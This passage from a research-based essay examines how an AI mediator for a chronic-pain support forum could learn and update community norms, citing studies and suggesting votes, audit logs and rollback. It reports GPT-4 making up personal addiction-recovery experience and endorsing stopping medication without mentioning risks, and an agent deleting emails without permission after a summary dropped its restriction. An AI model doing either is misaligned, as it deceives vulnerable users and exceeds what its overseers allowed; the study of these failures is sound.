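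$$K_\sigma(x, x_j) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x - x_j \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Identical embeddings have a closeness of 1, and closeness falls towards 0 as the distance between embeddings grows. The bandwidth $\sigma$ controls how quickly it falls, and Gerard and Volkova derive $\sigma$ from the median distance between replies. Taking the logarithm doesn't change the order of the candidates, so the one with the highest average closeness ranks first.

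Suppose there were three accepted replies instead of 150, and $\sigma$ were 1. A sympathetic candidate at distances of 0.5, 0.5 and 1 from them would have closeness values of 0.88, 0.88 and 0.61, which average 0.79. A list of clinics at distances of 1.5, 2 and 2 would average only 0.20.

The method trains the model on pairs of candidate replies and treats the higher-scoring reply in each pair as preferred, whereas people normally supply these preferences. It uses direct preference optimization, a standard technique that adjusts a model's weights to make the preferred reply more probable relative to the other.

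This method stores the norm in the model's weights. An operator could instead leave the model unchanged, have it draft several replies, and post the one with the highest score. Gerard and Volkova don't evaluate this option, but it would keep the norm in stored examples that members could inspect and delete.

### How well density predicts approval

Gerard and Volkova tested the idea on pairs of Reddit replies to the same post, where votes showed which reply members preferred. They counted how often the reply with the higher density was also the preferred one. Guessing would be right half the time. For comparison, they estimated density from 1,000 random replies regardless of the situation, and tested a model trained on people's actual preferences.

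| Subreddit | Density among similar posts | Density across all posts | Model trained on preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/askhr | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| r/askbaking | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| r/askculinary | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| r/askhistorians | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| r/changemyview | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| r/asksocialscience | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| r/asksciencefiction | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.72 |

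Averaged over the seven communities, the density method was right 64% of the time and the model trained on preferences 72%. The density method therefore achieved nearly two thirds of the trained model's improvement over guessing, without anyone labelling a reply. Restricting the comparison to similar posts helped, since density across all posts averaged 57%.

However, the reference replies in this test included those that members had voted down as well as those they preferred. The density therefore measured how typical a reply was, not how well members had received it. The test shows that Reddit users tend to prefer the more typical of two replies, but a method built on this tendency will give a low score to an unusual reply that members would have loved.

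Accuracy also rose with the strength of agreement among voters (a rank correlation of 0.48), so the method is least accurate when members disagree, as they may well do while a norm is changing.

Gerard and Volkova then applied the method to communities where nobody had labelled any preferences. These were eating-disorder communities on Reddit, Twitter and specialist forums, and groups documenting a conflict on the Russian network VKontakte. The main comparison was with ordinary fine-tuning, which trains the same small model to imitate the community's posts. Judges preferred the density-trained model in 53.8% of comparisons for Reddit, 57.6% for the forums, 56.9% for Twitter and 55.3% for VKontakte. (The paper's text gives 58.8% for Reddit, which contradicts its table.) The margin of error is 3.1 points, so the Reddit result is barely better than chance. Judges preferred the density-trained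 model to one with no community training 72% to 81% of the time, which suggests that most of the gain comes from training on the community's posts in any form.

The judges were three language models. Gerard and Volkova checked them against human experts on 200 examples. The experts agreed with one another only moderately, and the models' judgments matched the expert majority 78% of the time.

The method also needs enough accepted replies that are similar to the candidate replies it ranks. It failed in one case where people in an eating-disorder community were discussing whether pharmacy-made copies of the drug semaglutide are safe. Neither candidate made sense in that discussion, but the method still had to rank them, and it put a sentence about the keto diet first.

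Gerard and Volkova recommend the method for stable communities with established norms and plenty of posts. They write that communities that are small, polarised or changing quickly still need explicit human supervision. The pain forum is small and its norms are changing. If it gets 30 new threads a week and three of them contain bad news, the 150 most similar posts go back almost a year. If members began to welcome practical suggestions, about three quarters of the reference replies would still predate that change after three months. A smaller reference set would reflect the change sooner, and accuracy did not depend much on the exact number, but a set that is too small would not give a stable estimate.

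### Acceptance is not endorsement

Even a perfect estimate of what members accept would not show whether they endorse it. A post may stay up because nobody saw it. A heart under bad news usually expresses support for the person who posted it and is weak evidence of what members think of the wording. Members may also tolerate something they privately dislike because they think everyone else is fine with it.

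This problem is serious in eating-disorder communities. Some online communities present anorexia as a lifestyle rather than an illness. *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (2024) describes how they give people who feel misunderstood a sense of belonging, but *Radicalized by Thinness* (2023) reports that they also often promote extreme calorie restriction, purging and over-exercising. A member who announces a fast there may get warm replies from people who care about her. From these replies, a density estimate would identify encouragement as the accepted response to fasting. On Twitter, where replies count as acceptance, an alarmed reply would count in favour of the post as much as an admiring one.

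Gerard and Volkova worked with clinicians to select their data, and the eating-disorder reply they print as an example is gentle and harmless. But their judges assessed whether replies were relevant and sounded authentic, and nobody assessed whether they would be good for the reader. In a community that admires fasting, encouragement to fast could do well on both criteria, and the formula has no term that would lower its score. Gerard and Volkova acknowledge that acceptance "should not be treated as normative endorsement or consent", and that any correction of harmful norms has to come from outside the method, for instance by filtering the data.

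There is still a reasonable case for using acceptance. Asking people with eating disorders to rate sample replies could distress them, and outsiders might misjudge what the community considers appropriate. A norm can also exist without much private support, so acceptance can be fair evidence of the norm but poor evidence that a mediator should follow it. To find out whether members endorse the norm, somebody has to put it into words and show it to them.

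### Norms that suit members but not a mediator

A mediator can also go wrong by following a norm that members do endorse. Mittal and colleagues had GPT-4 answer posts from the five opioid-recovery communities and used another language model to check the answers against their list of norms. Three experts then read 50 of the answers for possible harms.

GPT-4 did well on several of the written rules. For example, 94% of its answers respected anonymity and 99% avoided self-promotion. But 35% gave prescriptive guidance, which the rules also forbid, and only 5% met the unwritten expectation to cite sources.

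Some answers that followed a norm worried the experts as much as those that broke one. Members value replies from people who have been through the same thing, and 30% of GPT-4's answers shared lived experience, all of it invented. In one, GPT-4 told a frustrated patient, "I have been through the process of quitting subs myself" ("subs" is Suboxone, a medicine for opioid addiction). Other answers used words like "addicts", which members sometimes use jokingly about themselves but which can be stigmatising coming from a machine. GPT-4 also followed the norm of validating people's feelings when it told someone who wanted to stop their medication that this was completely valid, without mentioning the risks.

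Mittal and colleagues tested a 2023 version of GPT-4, which answered single posts with no follow-up conversation. Newer models may well give safer advice, but they would still have no lived experience to share, so they could follow this norm better only by making up more convincing stories. Whenever a mediator infers a norm from how people treat one another, someone needs to ask whether the norm makes sense for an AI system.

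### Noticing a norm that nobody mentions

A mediator can also pick up a norm without retraining, by reading the recent conversation in a thread. Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki (2026) tested in *LoSoNA* whether models do this when nobody tells them the norm.

The test's designers generated group chats of about 27 messages each and kept 38 after reviewing them by hand. Each chat has a hidden norm. For example, one group responds to bad news with a practical step instead of sympathy, and another answers yes-or-no questions with only "yes" or "no". Two or three messages in each chat demonstrate the norm, and the last message invites a reply from the model. The designers discarded chats in which a Gemini model followed the norm without seeing the demonstrations, so a politely helpful reply usually fails. Each model answered three times and passed a chat if at least two answers followed the norm.

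With no hint, the eight models passed 33.2% of the chats on average. Asking them to fit in with the group's tone and habits barely changed the average (32.2%). When the prompt mentioned that the conversation might contain a repeated pattern or norm, the average rose to 46.1%.

| Model | No hint | Told that a norm may exist |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.8% | 84.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.4% | 81.6% |
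| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36.8% | 47.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 34.2% | 36.8% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 28.9% | 36.8% |
| Gemma 3-27B | 21.1% | 31.6% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 36.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 23.7% | 23.7% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 account for most of the improvement. The average of the other six models rose only from 30% to 34%, and Mistral Medium 3.1 got worse. With 38 chats, small differences in the table mean little, but the jumps for the top two are too large to be chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro also served as the judge, which could have favoured its own answers. Winiarek and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 judge everything again and got the same overall pattern. When they checked 100 verdicts by hand, they agreed with 85, and most of the judge's errors were too strict.

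So the strongest models could often work out the norm but didn't look for it unless prompted. *Know Your Place* describes a similar weakness in Chinese language models, which failed to adapt to unstated differences in status, emotion and knowledge. A sentence in a mediator's instructions prompting it to look for the norm may be enough to fix this, although the operator should check that it doesn't make that particular model worse. Claude Fable 5 did better than Claude Opus 4.8 even without a hint, so later models may need less prompting.

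In LoSoNA, the chat ends with the model's reply, so nobody can object to it. *SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026), an earlier benchmark from the same company, lets the group respond. It put six models into simulated chats where the other participants, also language models, sanctioned breaches of a hidden norm. Claude Opus 4.7 backed down, for instance by apologising or changing its tone, after 84.3% of sanctions, and Mistral Medium 3.1 after 57.6%. Models responded to a direct rebuke 80% of the time but to mockery only 61% of the time, which matters on a forum where people rarely rebuke anyone directly. An apology also doesn't prove that the model has understood what it did wrong. On a stricter measure, only Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro repeated breaches less often as they saw more examples of the norm.

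### Which pattern does the group enforce?

Real conversations contain many patterns, most of which aren't norms. *Reading the Room* (Wynn et al.) tests whether a model can identify the one the group enforces.

In one experiment, two AI agents that know a group's norm discuss difficult exam questions with a newcomer that doesn't. The newcomer is a small model, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, and gets more answers right when it can read the others' reasoning. They share their reasoning only if its last message followed the norm, and otherwise reply "No response." The newcomer mostly watches at first and takes part more and more over 50 questions. The 48 norms are deliberately arbitrary. Messages might have to contain a lightning bolt, begin with the invented word "gramblix", or use "plok" in place of "therefore". The newcomer can hardly have known such a norm beforehand, so if it follows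 one, it must have learned it from the group.

In the simplest version, the newcomer had only a record of its last ten discussions. It rarely followed the norm, even when Wynn and colleagues used a much stronger Claude Sonnet model, and it got fewer than 30% of the exam questions right.

They then added what they call a normative module, in which a language model rewrites the newcomer's message before the others see it. They built four kinds:

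- Direct Edit gives the model past discussions and asks it to make the message consistent with them, without stating a rule.
- Infer + Edit first has the model describe the norm in a sentence or two and then apply the description.
- Contrastive has the model compare messages that followed the norm with newcomer messages that met a refusal, and revise its description as evidence comes in.
- Theory of Mind keeps notes on what each of the other agents seems to believe the norm is, and how strongly that agent teaches or enforces it.

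All four modules helped, but unevenly. Direct Edit did best: the newcomer followed the norm about 61% of the time. The model used inside the module mattered just as much. Averaged over the modules, Gemma 4 31B reached 69%, while Qwen3 8B and GPT-5 Nano reached about 35%. Infer + Edit ranged from 6% to 63% depending on the model.

In the next experiment, the agents that knew the norm also had personal habits, such as adding a star or using a favourite word. The newcomer could ignore these habits without penalty. The modules copied them anyway, which is called over-imitation, and those that followed the norm best also tended to copy the most habits. In one run, the Theory of Mind module correctly identified the norm, which was to include a lightning bolt, but it also listed a star and the words "side" and "velmish" as required. The two modules that use evidence of sanctions, Contrastive and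 Theory of Mind, still copied habits, but somewhat less than the others.

Young children also copy pointless actions, often because they take them for norms, but they do it less when copying has a downside for them. Wynn and colleagues tested whether the models would also copy less in that situation. They limited messages to 200 words and gave the other agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet. The newcomer and its module were both told the limit. The models copied the habits anyway and ran out of room for the norm and the answer. With Gemma 4 31B, the best model in the earlier tests, the share of correct answers and the rate of norm-following both fell by more than half.

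### What invented norms can show

This experiment deliberately removes knowledge that a real mediator would start with. For example, people often comfort each other after bad news in the text that models learn from, so a model needs little evidence to infer that a support forum expects it. The results are therefore more relevant to local customs, such as the pain forum's weather words, which a model could learn only from the forum itself.

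Some of the failures also have little to do with social understanding. Models followed the norm of using "true" exactly twice only about 5% of the time, probably because they count badly. With Direct Edit, one model followed the rule to begin with "gramblix" 62% of the time, but the same rule with "zorbax" only 2% of the time.

Using a small model as the newcomer is less of a weakness than it seems, because the module's model does the rewriting and memory alone also failed with Claude Sonnet. However, the figures for the module come mostly from small or medium-sized models, so we can't infer from them how much Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Fable 5 would over-imitate.

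The experiment was easier than real life in one respect. Every breach led to an immediate refusal from everyone, and nothing else did. When nobody answers a post on the pain forum, members may disapprove of it, or they may be offline. A model that confuses habits with norms when sanctions are as clear as in the experiment is likely to do so when they are hard to tell from ordinary silence.

LoSoNA's results look more optimistic, with the two best models passing over 80% of the chats, but the two benchmarks' results are compatible. In both, models did badly when given only the conversation and better once something directed them to the group's patterns. The benchmarks differ in what they count as success. Each LoSoNA chat has one planted norm, and the judge ignores additions that don't affect it, so a reply that followed the norm and also copied three people's quirks would pass. LoSoNA therefore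 measures whether a model can reproduce a visible pattern, which is easier than telling whether the group enforces it.

### One regular's dark jokes

One of the pain forum's ten regulars answers most bad news with a dark joke about his own spine. People are fond of him, and his jokes get plenty of hearts. If a mediator learns how to answer bad news from members' replies, many of the replies it learns from will be his jokes.

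The density method could even rank them first. Suppose 30 of the 150 reference replies are his jokes and the other 120 are sympathetic messages from various members. His jokes are much alike, so a new one in the same style might have a closeness of 0.9 to each of them and 0.1 to the rest, an average of 0.26. Sympathetic messages vary more. A new one might have a closeness of 0.25 to the other sympathetic messages and 0.1 to the jokes, which averages 0.22. The joke wins, although four out of five accepted replies were sympathetic, because one person repeating himself produces a denser cluster than many people who each find their own words. (How much weight very active members should have is a separate problem.)

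By the sanctions test, joking isn't a norm in the pain forum, because members who offer plain sympathy get thanked. A newcomer who once tried a joke got no replies, so the regular may be allowed to joke when others aren't. SCENE includes a norm under which members must answer bad news with dark one-liners, and sympathy is a breach. Someone who read only the jokes and the hearts could not tell a group with that norm from the pain forum.

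Wynn and colleagues suggest that future systems should work out whether the group would have sanctioned the same message without a particular feature. In a simulation, a model can do this by leaving out one feature at a time. On the pain forum, the mediator would have to withhold sympathy from someone in distress to see whether anybody objects, which no operator should allow. It can look for times when members happened to leave a feature out, but a forum with 40 active members a week may offer only a few. It would then have to ask the members: "Some replies to bad news include dark jokes. Should the mediator ever make one?" Many of the people who gave the hearts would probably say no.

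## When the mediator should change its conduct

The pain forum's members agreed on an instruction that lets the mediator make practical suggestions only when someone asks for them. Suppose that over one spring, more and more members respond to bad news with unrequested practical suggestions, such as a stretch or the name of a good physiotherapist, and get thanked for them. The update rule is the procedure for deciding when and how signals like these change the norm record.

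An update rule has to distinguish three questions. Whether the norm has changed is a factual question that depends on what members now expect and sanction. Whether the community has decided to change it depends on whether members have completed a procedure they accept as binding. Whether the mediator should change its conduct now depends on both answers, and on how much harm a mistake would do and how easily someone could undo it.

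The forum could drop a norm without discussing it, as it may be doing here. It could also vote for a norm, such as a warning on surgery photos, that nobody then follows. And sometimes the mediator has to change its conduct when the forum has neither adopted a new norm nor made a decision, for instance when one member asks it to leave her alone tonight.

### How often communities rewrite their rules

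The simplest update rule would be to wait until the community edits its written rules. *Reddit Rules and Rulers* (Leibmann, Weld and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on how long that takes. It used archived web pages to follow 67,545 rules in 5,225 Reddit communities from April 2018 to December 2023. On average, a community's set of rules stayed the same for 378 days. The researchers could date 6,645 additions of new rules to within a week, fewer than 1.3 per community in more than five years. The true number is higher because the archive often didn't allow dating that precise, but they still call additions "relatively rare events".

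The figure of 378 days is an average over periods rather than communities, so a community that edited its rules every month counts many times, while one that never did counts once. A typical community may therefore have gone longer without a change. The archive also has few copies of very small communities' pages, and the pain forum would be one of those communities. *Rule Development in Online Communities Amidst Growth and Generative AI*, a study of over five thousand subreddits during one year, links rule changes more closely to how fast a community is growing than to how big it is.

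A mediator that waited for edits to the rules would thus update its conduct about once a year. That is probably too slow, because interviews with community leaders suggest that norms change faster than rules do. *The Relational Origins of Rules in Online Communities* (Kiene, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 40 leaders of subreddits, fan wikis and servers in the Fediverse, a network of independently run social media sites. Leaders usually changed a rule because of a problem. Some of these problems came from growth. On a server for Boston musicians, promoters crowded out conversation, so the leader limited them to two posts per event. Other problems came with decline, and one wiki relaxed its requirements after members said they felt suffocated.

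But the leaders did not always act when they saw a problem. The moderators of one subreddit found time to improve its rules only when the COVID-19 pandemic kept them at home. An unchanged rule may therefore mean only that the volunteers were busy. When they do edit a rule, the edit may record a change that happened long before. One moderator described rewriting the rules "based off of how we actually have been applying them".

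Other rules had little to do with members' expectations. Several Fediverse leaders copied the rules of a large, respected server to show other servers that they moderated responsibly, since servers can block one another. A mediator that treated such a list as a description of what members expect would often be wrong. A rule edit is better evidence that somebody has made a decision than of what the norm is.

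### Speed against stability

If the mediator also uses faster signals, such as reactions, its operator has to choose how much weight to give to the latest ones. A moving average makes this choice explicit:

$$m_t = (1-a)\,m_{t-1} + a\,s_t$$

Here $s_t$ is today's signal, $m_{t-1}$ is yesterday's estimate, and $m_t$ is today's estimate. The weight $a$ is between 0 and 1, and a larger $a$ makes the estimate follow recent signals more closely. On the pain forum, the mediator could look at the day's thanks in bad-news threads and use as its signal the share that went to unrequested practical suggestions. The mediator starts making such suggestions when the estimate reaches 0.5.

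| | a = 0.5 | a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| The signal really shifts from 0.2 to 0.8 | Switches after 1 day | Switches after 7 days |
| A two-day burst at 1.0, from a base of 0.2 | Reaches 0.6 on the first day and switches | Reaches 0.28, then 0.35, and doesn't switch |
| Variance of the estimate, compared with the daily signal | 1/3 | 1/19 |

After a real shift, the estimate on day $n$ is $0.8 - 0.6(1-a)^n$, so it reaches 0.5 once $(1-a)^n$ has fallen to one half. The fast mediator takes one day to get there. The slow one takes seven, and until then it follows a norm that members have already abandoned.

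The burst shows the opposite risk. It might come from one widely read thread in which a physiotherapist happened to answer questions. The fast mediator switches at once. Its estimate is still exactly 0.5 on the day after the burst, so it doesn't switch back until the second day. For three days, it gives people advice the forum doesn't want. The slow mediator would switch only if the burst lasted five days. The formula doesn't factor in who is behind a burst, which is a separate problem.

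Even without a burst, the signal varies from day to day. The estimate is a weighted sum of past signals with weights $a$, $a(1-a)$, $a(1-a)^2$ and so on. The squared weights sum to $a/(2-a)$, so if the signals are independent, the estimate's variance is $a/(2-a)$ times the variance of one day's signal. The standard deviation of the fast estimate is 58% of the daily signal's, and that of the slow estimate is 23%.

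Small forums also provide less evidence. The pain forum gets only about three bad-news threads a week, so many days would bring no signal, and it would make more sense to update after each thread. If a thread counts as 1 when members preferred a practical reply and 0 when they didn't, then with $a = 0.5$, a single 1 always brings the estimate to at least 0.5. Under the old norm, where one thread in five comes out as 1, the mediator would keep changing its conduct even though the norm hadn't changed. With $a = 0.1$, it would be much steadier but would take about seven threads, or more than two weeks, to detect a real shift.

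A mediator that counted every signal since the forum began would be even slower to notice that a norm had changed. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory for AI agents that counts the evidence for and against each stored item. With $s$ signals for an item and $f$ against, it retires the item when $(s+1)/(s+f+2)$ drops below 0.3. Under this test alone, a norm with 50 signals for it would stay in memory even after 118 signals against it. The system therefore also retires an item if fewer than 34% of its recent outcomes support it.

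No value of $a$ makes the estimate both fast and steady. The operator can reduce flicker by using two thresholds, for example 0.6 to switch and 0.4 to switch back, but with $a = 0.1$ the response to the real shift then takes 11 days instead of 7. A better option is to let the estimate trigger a question to the members instead of a change in conduct. A false alarm then takes a minute of their attention, and nobody in distress gets the wrong reply because of it.

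### Where to store the change

The cost of a mistake also depends on where the operator stores the change. There are four main options.

| Store | Speed | Can members read it? | How to undo it | Spill-over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation context | Next message | Yes, except for any summary the system makes | It ends with the thread | Little outside the thread |
| Written instructions | Minutes after an edit | Yes | Restore the old line | Every thread that the wording covers |
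| Retrieved examples | Minutes after someone adds or removes one | Yes, but nobody has stated the norm behind them | Remove the examples | Situations that resemble an example |
| Per-community weights | Days to months | No | Return to an earlier version | Possibly conduct unrelated to the norm |

The conversation context is the text of the current thread, which the model receives with each new message. It suits requests like "no suggestions tonight, please". But when a conversation gets too long for the model, many systems replace the older part with a summary, and such requests easily get lost. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, told an AI agent to suggest which emails to delete but to wait for approval before deleting any. The agent never deleted anything before the summary. Afterwards, it deleted emails without permission in 30 of 100 sessions, and in 28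 of those the summary had left out the restriction. Across their wider tests, summaries kept only 17% of such restrictions.

Those tests mostly inserted a restriction into a long, unrelated conversation, which probably makes it easier to lose. In 44 real coding sessions, *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that summaries kept 81% of what users had asked for, but dropped 14 of the 39 instructions about how the agent should work, a much higher rate than for instructions about what to build. A request for no suggestions is about how to behave, so it is the kind of instruction that summaries dropped more often. To keep restrictions from being lost, Wang and colleagues copied them into a separate list and attached it to the summary, which kept over 90% of them. A mediator could do the same with each member's requests.

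Retrieved examples, the past exchanges that the system looks up when a similar situation arises, become harmful when the norm reverses. Zhou and colleagues simulated tasks in which the right action changed without warning. After the reversal, an agent that kept all its old examples succeeded 21% of the time, against 31% for an agent with no memory and 95% for one that retired contradicted examples to an archive, where people could still inspect them. Simple programs made the decisions, so the figures compare ways of storing examples and don't predict how a language model would do. Labelling an old entry as invalid may not be enough. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tested five memory systems and found none that enforced revocation in every case.

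Per-community weights are the hardest to control. Training them is feasible, as Ghaffari, Hosio and colleagues (2026) showed in *RedditPersona* by training adapters (small sets of extra weights added to a model) on comments from 112 subreddits. But *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) reports that training a model towards one trait also shifted others. In one model, even training on "nothing in particular" shifted traits about half as much as these side effects typically did. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) shows that training on one behaviour can bring out another that the model associates with the same character. If the forum trained its mediator to be more practical about bad news, the mediator might also become more forward in disputes, and members could not find a line of text that explained why.

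On these comparisons, written instructions are the best place for most changes. They also give members something definite to vote on.

### When a model rewrites its own instructions

A model could save people the work of updating its written instructions by rewriting them after each thread, but a rewrite can make its performance worse. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, describe an agent that used various apps to complete tasks and rewrote all its notes after each step. By step 60, the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens (words or parts of words), and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model condensed the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it achieved with no notes. The researchers call this context collapse.

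Even a much smaller collapse would harm the pain forum. A model that tidied up the mediator's instruction might produce "be kind and don't give unsolicited medical advice". This omits the exception for urgent care that the 12 members needed four drafts to get right, though it still looks like a fair summary.

*Agentic Context Engineering* addresses this by keeping the notes as separate numbered entries. The model proposes small additions or changes, and ordinary code merges them into the list, so no single step can erase everything. Each entry also has counters for how often the model marked it helpful or harmful.

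This prevents sudden collapse, but it doesn't ensure that the entries are good. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth*, ran the same procedure three times on the same tasks in different orders. The agent scored 82.5, 58.9 and 30.0 with the resulting notes, compared with 78.4 without any. The counters didn't expose one harmful rule, which told the agent always to give an answer when it finished a task, although many tasks didn't call for one. The model had marked the rule as helpful 123 times and never as harmful. It could check that the agent was following the rule, but not how the agent would have done without it.

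Repeated rewriting can also make notes worse when they are based on correct material. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without notes. They gave it the correct solution to each puzzle and had it update its notes after each one. After ten rounds, it could solve only about half of them. When it wrote the notes from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle.

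Stronger models have this problem too. In a longer test, where agents managed their own notes, GPT-5.5 rose from 78% to 80% and then fell to 68% after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58% and ended at 48%, keeping some of its gain, but the other two models finished no better than they had been without notes.

One cause is that rewriting a lesson tends to remove the conditions under which it applies. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) likewise found that broad lessons did more damage than specific ones, and that narrowing a harmful lesson could preserve what was useful in it. None of these experiments involved social norms, and their tasks had right answers, which a forum mostly lacks. Still, norms are very sensitive to losing their conditions, since they apply to types of situation. For example, if "suggest something practical to members who ask" is shortened to "suggest something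 practical", a mediator following it would break the forum's norm by giving suggestions to members who didn't ask.

The model can help by drafting changes to single entries, but it shouldn't rewrite the whole text or decide alone which entries to keep. The operator should save the threads behind each entry so that a person can check the wording against what members wrote.

### Correction inside a thread

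Members often correct a mediator long before anyone edits its instructions. If somebody writes "she didn't ask for tips", a considerate participant would apologise and stop. *Agents Repair — or Just Reply?* (Zhang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) studied whether AI agents do this on Moltbook, a forum where the participants are AI agents. When somebody challenged a comment, for example by asking for a source or saying it was wrong, the comment's author came back to the exchange in 1.2% of cases on Moltbook, compared with 40.9% in five Reddit communities with similar topics.

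The software that detected challenges was less reliable on Moltbook, where 22% of the challenges it flagged were real, compared with 66% on Reddit. Correcting for this reduces the gap between the platforms in how often a challenge got any reply from about 33-fold to about 11-fold, which is still large. The study also covers only three weeks of one new platform.

The agents could generally write a decent correction, and the few that returned often did. To find out what stopped the others, the researchers gave four models the same challenges under different conditions. Seeing the text of the challenge mattered most overall. GPT-5.4 used words of repair, such as "you're right" or "to clarify", in 40.9% of cases when it saw the challenge and in 7.8% when it didn't. Showing it a comment of the same length on a related topic that contained no challenge made no difference (7.3%). Notifying a model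 that someone had replied helped less, and made one model do slightly worse.

This fits the simulated chats in SCENE, where the models saw every rebuke and most models backed down more often than not. A mediator that runs only when somebody mentions it by name would never receive "she didn't ask for tips" if the member posted it two messages later without naming it. The operator therefore has to pass on every reply to the mediator's messages, including late ones. The mediator may also apologize without changing its conduct, so it makes sense to check its next few messages.

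The mediator can accept most corrections immediately within the thread. If it wrongly holds back a suggestion, for example, a member can ask for one. The correction should also be recorded as one signal among others, without changing the standing instruction. Some corrections need a different response. If a member objects that the mediator mentioned urgent care to someone with sudden symptoms, the mediator should keep following the instruction, explain it briefly, and tell the member where to propose a change.

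### When the written rule and the practice disagree

Corrections and reactions may eventually show that members no longer follow a rule. Suppose the forum's pinned rules allow each member one new thread a day. On bad nights people start three threads, others answer all of them, and nobody has complained for a year. The mediator could follow the rule, follow the practice, or ask which to follow.

The mediator has reason to follow the written rule because somebody decided on it, everyone can read it, and newcomers who don't yet know the practice rely on it. Members may also want to keep an unenforced rule for the rare case in which someone floods the forum. But volunteers often leave outdated rules in place for lack of time, as the interviews by Kiene and colleagues show, which is a reason to follow the practice instead. A mediator that reminded a member of the limit would be enforcing something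 that nobody there wants. Asking members avoids both mistakes, but with 40 active members a week, they would soon tire of questions.

The mediator should remind or criticise someone only when that person's conduct goes against both the rule and the practice, because mistaken silence does little harm. So it should let the third thread pass. If a rule protects people from serious harm, as the one about medicines does, the mediator should follow it until the community changes it, however many members ignore it. For harmless matters of style in its own messages, such as length, it can follow the practice. Other disagreements between rule and practice are worth asking about, and the mediator can collect them and ask once a month.

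*LEDGER* (Islam, Shuvo and colleagues, 2026) shows how to handle this in software. In its memory system, a language model proposes what to record, and fixed rules decide what happens to each proposal. A claim that repeats the current entry counts as further support for it. A claim that contradicts the entry replaces it if the claim's source is at least as trustworthy as the entry's. Otherwise, the system files the claim as disputed. The system adds a claim on a new subject as an entry if its source is trustworthy enough, and puts it on hold if not.

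On the forum, a vote could rank highest, a moderator's edit next, and a pattern inferred from reactions lowest. Reactions to unrequested suggestions could then not replace the agreed instruction, but they would show up as a dispute. In LEDGER, the AI system's own messages can never create or change an entry. A mediator needs the same restriction, because otherwise its reminders would count as evidence for the norms they repeat.

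Islam and colleagues tested the design in their own simulation, using facts from coding projects. An extended version answered 91.1% of questions correctly on data they had set aside, against 83.3% for a model that reread the whole history. The two did equally well on an existing benchmark of long conversations. The design assumes that the ranking of sources is right, and when it isn't, a correct new claim can stay in dispute indefinitely. This is a nuisance when the claim is about a project's database version, but it would be a serious fault with a norm, because most changes in a norm start as practice, the lowest-ranked source. The mediator should therefore ask the members about a growing dispute, whereas LEDGER only keeps disputes for later inspection.

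### From a signal to a change

The pain forum could deal with the spring's change in six steps.

1. Propose. When the slow estimate ($a = 0.1$) passes 0.5, the model drafts a change to one entry in the instructions: "After bad news, begin with sympathy. You may then offer one comfort measure, unless the member says they don't want suggestions." The proposal shows the old wording next to the new one and links to the threads that prompted it. Members can also open a proposal themselves, as in Botender, without waiting for the estimate.

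2. Notify. The proposal stays pinned for two weeks, because only 40 of the 400 members are active in any one week. The mediator adds a link to it when it replies to bad news, so that the people whom the change would affect most get to see it. Its conduct stays the same in the meantime.

3. Trial. During those two weeks, the system drafts a second reply to each bad-news thread under the new wording but posts only the reply under the current one. Volunteers compare the drafts and rerun the forum's saved test cases. A randomised trial would be more rigorous. Pham and colleagues included groups of lessons at random in practice tasks and compared the agent's success with and without each group, which raised average success to 66.9, from 55.5 with all the lessons. But by their formula for the variance, it could take about 100 threads to detect a 20-point difference in how often members approve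 of a reply. The pain forum would need about eight months to get that many. Six threads and some saved cases can at least reveal gross errors, such as a cheerful tip about heat pads for the member who can't stop shaking.

4. Confirm. Members vote under whatever procedure they have for changing rules. If the vote is tied, the old entry remains. Kiene and colleagues describe a subreddit for trading plants whose polls often ended close to 50/50. Its leaders shelved the question and asked again a month later.

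5. Log. The system records the new entry with its date, the result of the vote and the threads behind it. It moves the old entry to an archive that the mediator doesn't use. As *MoM* (2026) points out, a memory that simply overwrites old entries cannot recover from a wrong change.

6. Roll back. If the new conduct goes badly, a moderator restores the old entry and reruns the test cases. The operator also has to look for anything that the system derived from the new entry, such as stored examples or summaries. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) warns that deleting a lesson doesn't by itself remove its influence on what came later.

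After an abrupt shift in the norm, this process would take between five and six weeks: a little over two to detect the shift, two for advance notice and a trial, and one for the vote. That is slower than an immediate reaction but faster than Reddit communities, which typically went 378 days without changing their rules.

The members should also review the change again after six months. Leibmann and colleagues found that Reddit comments about a community's governance became slightly more positive after a new rule, but that the effect wore off in about six months. They suspect that the improvement came partly from members seeing that the moderators were paying attention. If so, members might welcome almost any change to the mediator at first, and their early approval would be weak evidence that this one was right.

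If the mediator starts upsetting people, any moderator should be able to pause it or switch off a single instruction immediately, without going through the six steps first, and explain the decision afterwards. Stopping the mediator requires less evidence than giving it something new to do, because members responded to one another's bad news before it arrived and can do so again for a week.

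## Drift: change that nobody decided on

The six steps above work only if somebody notices a change and proposes it, but a mediator's conduct can also change without a proposal. Its operator may update software, or the mediator may pick up the mood of a thread or keep choosing whatever earns thanks. Context collapse and over-imitation can have the same effect. Drift is a change in the mediator's conduct that the community has not decided on and would not endorse if shown it. If the mediator's replies get shorter without anyone deciding they should, but members like the change, it isn't drift, and a vote can confirm it.

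### Showing members the before and after

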